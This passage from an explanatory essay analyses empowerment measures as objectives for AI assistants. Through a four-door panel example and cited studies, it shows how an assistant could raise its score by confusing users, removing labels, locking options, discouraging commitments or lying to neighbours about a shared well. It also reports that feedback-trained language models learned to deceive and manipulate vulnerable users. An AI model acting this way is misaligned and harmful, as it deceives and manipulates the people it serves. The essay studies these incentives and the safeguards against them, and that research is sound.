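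They also conjecture that an explanation most people would accept is probably longer than these, since it has to account for details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument about length depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any explanation short.

People can usually work out what others want well enough. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. The weak assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to reject the opposite planner. But it doesn't settle whether the person who presses the first button 90% of the time sometimes slips or sometimes wants another door, because the person does better than chance in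 either case. Asking the person may help, but people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

The score is 0.63 bits under all these explanations. An assistant that repairs the first button raises the score and helps a person who wants the first door. It would also raise the score of somebody who was trying to stop pressing that button.

### Goals a person does not have

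Individual power can distinguish between these people, but only because the assistant already has a goal-conditioned policy for each of them. Such a policy is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, with goals in place of rewards. Observing someone shows at most how they act on the goals they actually pursue.

If someone has only ever pressed the first button, at least three goal-conditioned policies fit the record. They might press the matching button for any door they wanted, which gives an individual power of 2 bits. They might press the first button whatever they wanted, which gives 0 bits. Or they might always press the button before the one they need, and currently want the second door. They would then fail to open whichever door they wanted, and would have the lowest possible score. An assistant has a reason to maintain the other three buttons under the first policy but not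 under the second.

Heitzig and Potham avoid using people's actual goals partly because, they argue, those goals change and can't be identified. But this also makes a goal-conditioned policy hard to learn from everyday behaviour, because the learner has to know which goal lay behind each action. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their results describe the modelled person, and apply to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

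### Learning how people make mistakes

One approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people in 14-by-14 grids. Some chose perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or were too confident or too cautious about slipping. Each kind also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula.

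A neural network learned how these people turned rewards into actions. In one version, it first trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. In another, it had no known rewards, so it first learned to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table compares these with methods that assume a fixed planner. The middle column gives the reward an assistant earned by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all the simulated people. The last column gives the percentage of the perfect planner's actions that each method predicted correctly after the walls had moved.

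| Method | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume people are optimal | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| Assume people are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6 | 72.4 |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without any assumption that people are roughly competent, the network predicted their actions best but learned almost nothing about what they wanted. This version also predicted best for every other kind of simulated person. Predicting people's behaviour well in a new situation is therefore weak evidence of knowing what would help them.

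When the person planned perfectly, an exact calculation that assumed this obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for the more flexible learned planners. But the same calculation obtained only 8.7% when the person was Boltzmann-rational. Shah and colleagues suggest a middle course between learning everything and assuming one fixed bias. They also assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and they did not test their methods on real people.

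Later work makes similar trade-offs. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovers what simulated drivers pay attention to in real traffic scenes, but assumes that the drivers' reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes studies that used tasks with known rewards to estimate people's β or their false beliefs about how the world works. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with the responses a person is judging, because the same person can be reliable about one answer and biased about another.

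Mistakes can even make goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a person stands near a hole with rewards on either side. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one it is. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but this helps the observer only if they know the person is overoptimistic.

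*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows when an observer can detect a user's bias. The simulated user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. This user sees success rates of 90% and 70%. An unbiased user whose options really had those success rates would behave exactly the same way, so an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user it is. The proof depends on the observer not knowing the true success rates.

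Confirmation bias is easier to expose, because it depends on what the user already believes. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. If the user starts out confident enough, a limited number of failures can make the chance of a wrong diagnosis as small as the observer likes. But an assistant that ran this test would temporarily take away the user's control to learn how they use it.

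### A model that is slightly wrong

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much small mistakes in the model affect the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1. For some rewards, this error can be 0.5 or more even when the model of the person is right except for a tiny error in the discount factor γ or in how the person's actions affect the world. This applies to optimal people, Boltzmann-rational people and many others.

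An error in γ shows how this can happen. A person's reward function could include a large bonus for entering a room and a penalty for leaving it, sized to cancel exactly at their true γ. The bonus and penalty then have no effect on what the person does. An observer who uses a slightly different γ would calculate that they don't quite cancel, and however small the difference in γ, a large enough bonus makes the leftover amount outweigh everything the person really cares about.

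Few people have rewards like that, and these are worst-case results. Another of the theorems, about small errors in the observed policy, relies on people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes. Skalse and Abate point this out. They also show that the Boltzmann model tolerates several other kinds of error, and that an inferred reward is fairly safe to use in the environment where the observer learned it. The risk is greater in a new environment, and an assistant creates one when it changes how a person's world works.

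### One person's goal or everyone's behaviour

The theorems of Skalse and Abate concern inferred rewards, so they don't apply directly to individual power. Heitzig and Potham hope that a general model of how people pursue goals, based on statistical data about many of them, could replace information about a particular person. This is less intrusive than finding out what somebody wants. Researchers can also give volunteers a goal, such as opening the third door, and record how often they succeed. Since the goal is known, only the planner has to be learned.

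Some errors in a general model of human behaviour do little harm. If the model assumes that people slip 2% of the time on the four-door panel when they slip 10% of the time, individual power with ζ = 2 comes out as 1.94 bits instead of 1.70. If the same error affects every option equally, the assistant may still rank them correctly. The error matters more when the assistant has to decide how many options to offer, because the best menu length depends on how often people choose wrongly. An assistant that guesses the wrong goal may do more harm, for example by putting a block on top of the right one.

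Other errors affect only some goals. A model based mostly on people who can climb stairs would count every upstairs room as reachable for a wheelchair user. An assistant that relied on this model might place little value on a lift, although watching the person for a day would correct the mistake. The model therefore still needs information about the individual, but about their abilities rather than their wishes. Abilities are often easier to observe than wishes and usually change more slowly.

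In another respect, the general model requires more information than knowing what someone wants, because a goal-conditioned policy has to describe their behaviour for every goal on a list, not just identify one of them. Researchers can test such a policy by assigning volunteers goals that involve doors or menus, but they can't assign the goal of having a child or changing career. For goals like these, the model has to rely on data from people who chose them, and those people may differ from the person the assistant is helping in ways that affect whether they succeed.

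## How each measure can reward changing the person

An assistant can raise a person's measured influence by changing their surroundings or by changing how they act. The formula for mutual information separates these when we write it the other way round:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

A person's effective empowerment for one step is the entropy of their action under their actual policy, minus the uncertainty about that action that remains once an observer has seen the outcome. The entropy is high when the person is hard to predict. An assistant can lower the remaining uncertainty by improving the environment so that outcomes depend more closely on actions. It can raise the entropy by getting the person to vary their actions more, or by leaving their habits alone and steering them into states where they are undecided.

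### Repairing the panel or persuading its user

When the person who presses the first button 90% of the time uses the panel whose fourth button opens the third door, their presses have an entropy of 0.63 bits. The third door opens one time in fifteen, and an observer who sees it open can't tell which of two buttons the person pressed. That leaves 0.07 bits of uncertainty on average, so effective empowerment is 0.56 bits.

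Repairing the button removes the doubt and adds 0.07 bits. If the assistant instead persuades the person to press all four buttons equally often, the entropy of their presses rises to 2 bits and the doubt to 0.5. The score is then 1.5, a gain of 0.94 bits, which is about fourteen times the gain from the repair. Even getting the person to press the first button 88% of the time instead of 90% would add slightly more than the repair does.

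More varied behaviour can be a good sign, for instance if the person has discovered what is behind the other doors. But the score rises just as much if they have become confused.

An assistant can steer a person without persuading them. Someone who drinks coffee every morning scores 0 bits, like the expert who always presses the first button. If the assistant lets the coffee run out and the person then chooses evenly among four teas, they score 2 bits.

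An assistant can exploit this without understanding it, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score. The Overcooked experiments in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* would have revealed little of this problem, because the simulated cook was a fixed imitation of recorded players. The assistant could affect which situations the cook met, but not how the cook acted in a given situation.

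### The same changes under each measure

The next table shows the scores, in bits, after several changes an assistant could make. The starting point is the working panel and a person who wants the first door and slips 10% of the time. Individual power, which counts the goals a fallible person could reach, again uses ζ = 2.

| Change | Capacity | Effective empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
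| None | 2 | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| The person learns to slip only 2% of the time | 2 | 0.17 | 1.94 |
| The person comes to want each door equally often | 2 | 2 | 1.70 |
| The assistant removes the labels, and the person presses at random | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| The assistant locks the first button away, and the person presses the others equally often | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.28 |

Effective empowerment penalises the lesson and rewards the two acts of sabotage. Locking away the person's favourite button more than doubles their score, because they no longer have an obvious choice.

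Using capacity removes the incentive to make people vary their actions more, because capacity doesn't depend on their habits. On the faulty panel, repairing the fourth button adds 0.42 bits of capacity, while persuading the person to act differently adds none. But capacity is calculated for an ideal user who knows what every button does, so it also gives the assistant no reason to leave the labels in place.

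### Keeping decisions open

The person's behaviour matters again when the assistant plans ahead, because the assistant adds up the capacities of the states it expects to follow, and those states depend on what the person decides.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes the risk that an assistant could discourage a couple from having a child. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the couple can spend their holiday in any of eight places, or in either of two if they have a young child. Each year without a child, they can also decide to have one, so they have ten possible outcomes (eight without a child and two with one), or 3.32 bits. Once they have the child, they have two outcomes, or 1 bit. An assistant that adds up these yearly scores gains 2.32 bits for every year the couple puts off having a child.

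If the assistant made it impossible for them to have a child, their capacity would fall to 3 bits. The assistant scores best when they always could have a child but never do. So although capacity takes no account of their habits, it gives the assistant a reason to talk them into waiting, but not to stop them by force.

The numbers depend on counting only holidays. A child also gives the couple many new options, and a calculation that included them might favour having a child. But any commitment that removes more options than it adds would cause the same problem, and the designers' choice of what to count would determine which commitments those are.

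Critics of empowerment often cite the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered and never let the craft land when its empowerment bonus was too large. Advocates reply that the game is too short to be a fair test. If fuel were limited and the crew had years of work after landing, a craft that landed safely would keep more options than one that ran out of fuel. This is a good reply about landing, but it relies on a longer horizon, which also makes an assistant more reluctant to let people use up what they have.

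The proxy probably also caused part of the lander's trouble. It simulated random thruster inputs from each position, so it would not have reflected the copilot overriding the player. A correct calculation includes the assistant's own policy, and it gives a player whose inputs do nothing zero capacity, even if the craft could go to many places.

People sometimes give up options on purpose. A tourist in a deep-sea submarine can't leave for several hours, and a protester tied to a tree can't go anywhere. Advocates describe many such cases as exchanges of one kind of option for another. The tourist comes home with a story that may win them friends, and the protester gains influence over whether the tree is still standing that evening. The protester cares more about the tree, but capacity does not measure this. It assigns at most 1 bit to the protester's influence over the tree and 3 bits to being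 free to go to any of eight places that afternoon.

An assistant might also make people want money and power more, because they would then end up in states with more options. Advocates answer that an AI more capable than people could earn wealth for them faster than it could change them. It would then not need persuasion to make people rich, but it would still gain by discouraging them from spending the money. And an assistant that is better at conversation than at business might find it easier to persuade people to pursue wealth than to earn it for them.

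Individual power has a similar problem with commitments. If each of the couple's outcomes is a goal they can reach reliably, their individual power also falls from 3.32 bits to 1. However, Heitzig and Potham don't have the assistant simply add up bits over time. They penalise low power more heavily, to protect people when they have the fewest options. For one person, with the exponents that control this penalty set to 1, the cost at each moment is

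$$2^{-I(s)} = \frac{1}{\sum_g C_g(s)^\zeta},$$

which is one divided by the number of goals if the person can reach each of them with certainty. Going from ten goals to two raises the yearly cost from 0.1 to 0.5. Going from 1,000 goals to 200 raises it only from 0.001 to 0.005. Under this objective, an assistant has little reason to obstruct a commitment by somebody with plenty of other options, and a much stronger reason when the person has few.

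### Skills, habits and beliefs

Heitzig and Potham assume that people can't see the assistant's policy but do adapt to what it has done in the past. A past lesson can therefore change how well someone chooses now. As the table shows, reducing slips from 10% to 2% adds about a quarter of a bit of individual power. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to teach people useful skills, though they call this an intuition and don't prove it.

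The assistant could also do the task itself. Suppose a person has forgotten how to press the buttons alone, so they have 2 bits while the assistant presses them and 0 if it breaks down. With lessons, they would have 1.70 bits either way. An assistant that averages these figures prefers teaching only if it expects to break down more than 15% of the time. To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant assume some chance at every step that it will fail, or even that it will turn against people and minimise their power. The designers have to choose that chance, and if they set it too high, the assistant will undervalue help it could reliably have given.

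Individual power also rewards breaking habits. The person who presses the first button automatically 30% of the time would go from 1.30 bits to 2 bits without the habit. Sometimes the person would want this, but people also keep routines because they like them or because choosing takes effort, and the formula includes neither reason.

Persuading somebody to want a different door doesn't change their individual power, because the sum covers every goal on the list whether or not they hold it. This protection depends on giving all the goals the same weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way in which the assistant gradually learns what a person wants and weights the goals accordingly. Suppose the person can reliably open the first door and succeeds with each of the other three half the time, and the assistant starts by giving all four goals equal weight. If the assistant persuades the person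 to want only the first door and updates its beliefs to match, the person's score rises by 1.19 bits, so making someone's wishes easier to satisfy would count as giving them power.

According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an assistant that maximises people's ability to attain goals can also game the choice of which goals count. They study this failure and a possible repair in a companion manuscript. It could happen, for example, if the designers update the list of goals from what people say they want. If the assistant gets people to mention ten easy new goals, a person who could reliably attain four goals on the list can now attain fourteen, and their individual power rises from 2 to 3.81 bits.

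Heitzig and Potham also expect that their assistant might sometimes mislead people about each other. Suppose two neighbours share a well, and each takes too much water when they think nobody is checking. The assistant could falsely tell each of them that the other measures the water level every evening. Both would then take less, the well would last, and both could attain more of their goals.

As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest, but don't test, penalising the assistant for any difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the assistant's own model predicts. This would discourage the lie about the well, but it requires a way to measure beliefs and wouldn't cover lies about anything other than others' behaviour, such as how much water is left. The assistant could also reduce the penalty by getting people to behave as others already expect.

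### An interface that adapts while its user does

*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) studies a system in which the person and the machine change together. The aim is to build interfaces, such as one that turns muscle signals into movements of an artificial limb, without knowing what the user is trying to do or asking for feedback. The system starts with a random translation from commands to actions. It observes the user struggling with that translation, scores the result, and uses the scores so far to choose the next translation to try.

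The user's influence on the next state isn't a good enough score, because shuffling the keys of a keyboard leaves it unchanged. This is a simple case of the swapped controls that leave goal revelation unchanged. Reddy and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, the information that the current situation gives about the user's command. With $x_t$ for the command and $s_t$ for the state, the sum is

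$$I(s_t; x_t) + I(x_t; s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = H(x_t) - H(x_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The idea is that people use a confusing interface less consistently. They guess under time pressure or try one command after another, so their commands are harder to predict from the situation. Reddy and colleagues considered rewarding consistency alone, but an interface could earn that reward by frustrating people until they always gave the same command. The term $H(x_t)$ prevents this by rewarding varied commands across situations.

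Even with this repair, a confused user can score as high as a skilled one, because the entropy of the command in a given situation adds to the user's influence and subtracts equally from their consistency. Suppose a screen shows which of the four doors a person needs, with each equally likely, and every button works. A skilled user presses the matching button, so the screen gives 2 bits about the press, and the press gives no further information about which door opens. A confused user presses at random, so the screen gives 0 bits about the press, and the press gives 2 bits about which door opens. Both users score 2 bits in total.

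The measure separates the skilled user from the confused one if some commands have no visible effect. If half of all presses fail to register, the skilled user still scores 2 bits, because the screen shows what they pressed, while the confused user scores 1 bit. The repair therefore depends on both the interface and how the user reacts to it.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the score on 540,000 time steps of recordings from earlier studies, in which people typed by eye gaze, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander. In four of the five datasets, interfaces with higher scores tended to be better for the user's task, and the average rank correlation was 0.43.

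One set of Lunar Lander recordings at first gave a strong negative correlation. The assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence on the next moment but increased it later in the game. The correlation became positive when Reddy and colleagues measured influence on the end of the game instead. Because they made this change after seeing the first result, the positive correlation is weaker evidence that the score works. They acknowledge that needing to know the right time scale in advance is a limitation.

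In a further experiment, 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor to targets after the system had rotated the mouse's directions. The system tried up to 30 angles with each person, for ten rounds each. In less than half an hour, it found angles that let people reach the targets much more directly than random ones did, and the score correlated strongly with performance (0.87).

The system usually settled on either an ordinary mouse or an exactly inverted one, on which moving left sends the cursor right. People find an inverted mouse fairly easy to learn, so this did little harm. But with the inverted mouse, the user adapted to the interface rather than the other way round, and the score gave the system no reason to prefer the ordinary mouse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a measure based on attaining goals would fall as soon as somebody shuffled the controls, without any assumption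 about how users react to confusion. However, that measure requires a list of goals, which Reddy and colleagues had set out to avoid.

### When influence over the person is useful

Causal incentive analysis gives a general way to find these problems before building an assistant. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a diagram of the agent's decision, the score it tries to maximise, and other relevant things in the world, with an arrow wherever one affects another. In one of their examples, a system recommends posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The designers want the system to get clicks through the direct effect, not by changing the user's opinions.

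An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if being able to set that variable separately, to the value a different decision would have produced, would change the best score the agent could get. For a single decision, a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score.

The assistant can affect effective empowerment by changing the person's policy. Changing the person's habits doesn't affect the capacity of a single state, but it can affect the sum of capacities over future states, because habits influence which states the person reaches. The assistant can affect individual power by changing the person's skills, habits or beliefs. Changing their current goal has no effect on individual power if the assistant gives all goals equal weight, both when scoring a state and when predicting what the person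 will do. It can have an effect if the assistant weights goals by what the person seems to want.

A chain of arrows in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Its size depends on the numbers, such as the 0.94 bits for persuasion and 0.07 for repair. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates these incentives from intentions. An instrumental control incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over something, while an intention concerns why an agent chose its policy. A trained assistant may therefore miss an opportunity that the diagram allows, or change people by accident while pursuing something else.

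### Evidence from systems trained on user feedback

Experiments with a different objective suggest that trained systems do find such opportunities. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who gave better feedback as a result. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. Extra safety training and filtering out bad responses helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

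These models maximised approval rather than influence measured in bits, and the users were simulated. But an assistant that learns to maximise effective empowerment during use is in a similar position, because its reward also depends on how people respond to it. The targeting result suggests that average behaviour could hide the problem, since an assistant might repair buttons for most people while confusing the few who are easily confused.

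In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed theoretically that treating people's preferences as fixed can implicitly reward a system for changing them. They also compared eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change, and found that each either permitted some undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

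One partial remedy they discuss is a shorter horizon. In the panel example, suppose the repair works at once, persuasion takes ten presses, and each press counts as soon as its door opens. Persuasion then earns more in total if the discount factor γ is above about 0.77, and the repair earns more below that. With a long conversation before each press, γ would have to be lower still for the repair to earn more. But an assistant that considers only the next few moments also has no reason to prevent slow harm or teach skills that take time to learn.

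### Scoring against a frozen policy

A simple way to remove the reward for persuasion is to record how the person behaves before the assistant arrives, and score every later state as if they still behaved that way. With this scoring, repairing the faulty panel adds 0.07 bits and persuading the person adds nothing.

The drawback of freezing the policy is that the assistant gets no credit when people make good use of an improvement. Someone who had avoided the fourth button because it was broken might gain 0.80 bits once they started using it, but the frozen policy would still record 0.07. The frozen policy also gives no guidance about a device the person has never used, and it becomes less accurate every year.

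Freezing the policy doesn't stop the assistant from steering people into situations where they were already undecided. If the record includes a few mornings without coffee, when the person picked a tea at random, the assistant still scores higher by letting the coffee run out. The designers could prevent this only by also freezing how often each situation occurs, but then the assistant would get no credit for bringing the person into new and better situations.

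Empower, the coding method that trains on existing programs, comes closest to using a frozen policy. Its assistant gets no reward for what a programmer does next, so it can't learn during training to make programmers less predictable. Its designers didn't present this as a safeguard or compare the method with one that learns from programmers' reactions.

### Removing the reward for influence

Path-specific objectives are a more flexible version of the same idea. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from parts of the world that they call delicate. These are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent scores an action $a$ as if the delicate part $Z$ had developed in the way it would have under some default action $\bar a$:

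$$\text{score}(a) = U\big(a,\, Z(\bar a)\big)$$

Here $U$ is the ordinary objective. Suppose $Z$ is the person's habits on the faulty panel and the default is to do nothing. The assistant again gets no reward for persuasion. If the person would have come to press the first button only 70% of the time anyway, and the others equally often, the assistant uses those future habits to value the repair, which is then worth 0.20 bits instead of the 0.07 bits under the frozen policy.

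Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows to the delicate part both from the agent's actions and from the rest of the world. Without the second cut, an assistant could change people's habits indirectly, for example by removing the labels from the panel.

The method has several costs:

- The assistant needs a causal model of what the person would have done otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally can't identify the effects the method needs.
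- The agent has no reason to change the person but may still do so as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that influence nobody intended is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, because people already think for themselves under influence from many directions.
- If skills count as delicate, the assistant has no reason to teach. If they don't, the designers have to separate skills from habits, beliefs and wishes, which often change together.

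Farquhar and colleagues tested their approach in a simulated content recommender. They did not apply it to empowerment.

### Comparing life with and without the assistant

*Non-Obstruction* (2020), an Alignment Forum essay, proposes a criterion that deals more directly with commitments. An assistant is non-obstructive if a person could achieve each of many possible goals at least as well with the assistant switched on as with it switched off.

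Locking away the first button fails this test because the chance of opening the first door falls from 90% to 0%. Removing the labels also fails because the chance falls to 25% for every door. An assistant that talked a couple out of having a child would fail too, if the model allows people to be persuaded to give up a goal they started with. Heitzig and Potham's formula for individual power holds the goal fixed during the calculation, so it would miss this change.

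A criterion that protects every goal can also prevent useful changes. If a repair makes three doors faster and one slightly slower, it fails the criterion because the goal involving the slower door is worse off. The designers have to remove unimportant or harmful goals from the set, and they still need a model of how the person would pursue each remaining goal.

Heitzig and Potham mention a looser constraint for an assistant that mainly pursues some other objective. The assistant may act only if it doesn't expect the action to reduce people's overall power in the long run. This would let it remove one option while adding two new ones, which non-obstruction would forbid. Heitzig and Potham don't test the constraint, and the original essay on non-obstruction makes a conceptual argument and doesn't include an experiment with empowerment.

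### Measuring influence without training on it

Designers can also measure people's influence and leave the measure out of training. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this for the lower bound on goal revelation that they calculate from usage records, because rewarding a system for scoring well on a measure corrupts the measure.

The floor compares people's success rate with the chance rate, assuming that all goals are equally likely. Suppose an assistant on the four-door panel persuades everyone to want the first door and then always opens it. Everyone attains their goal, while the chance rate, averaged over the listed goals, is a quarter, so the floor comes out at its maximum of 2 bits. But true goal revelation is 0, because everyone now has the same goal and the outcome carries no information about which goal a person had.

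If nobody trains the assistant on the floor, it has no incentive to do this, but it has no incentive to help either. Something else has to guide its behaviour, and somebody has to act when the reading falls. Developers who repeatedly discard versions with low readings are still selecting for high ones, though more slowly than a training algorithm would. They could limit this by ignoring some of the measurements when they choose a version, and by asking people directly whether their goals have changed.

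Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did not test the floor on records from a deployed assistant, and none of the empowerment experiments discussed here compares any of these safeguards with ordinary training. A basic comparison would need only the four-door panel, a simulated person whose habits respond to advice and missing labels, and an assistant that can repair buttons, give advice or remove labels. Training the assistant on effective empowerment, with and without each safeguard, would show whether it learns to repair the panel or to confuse the person.
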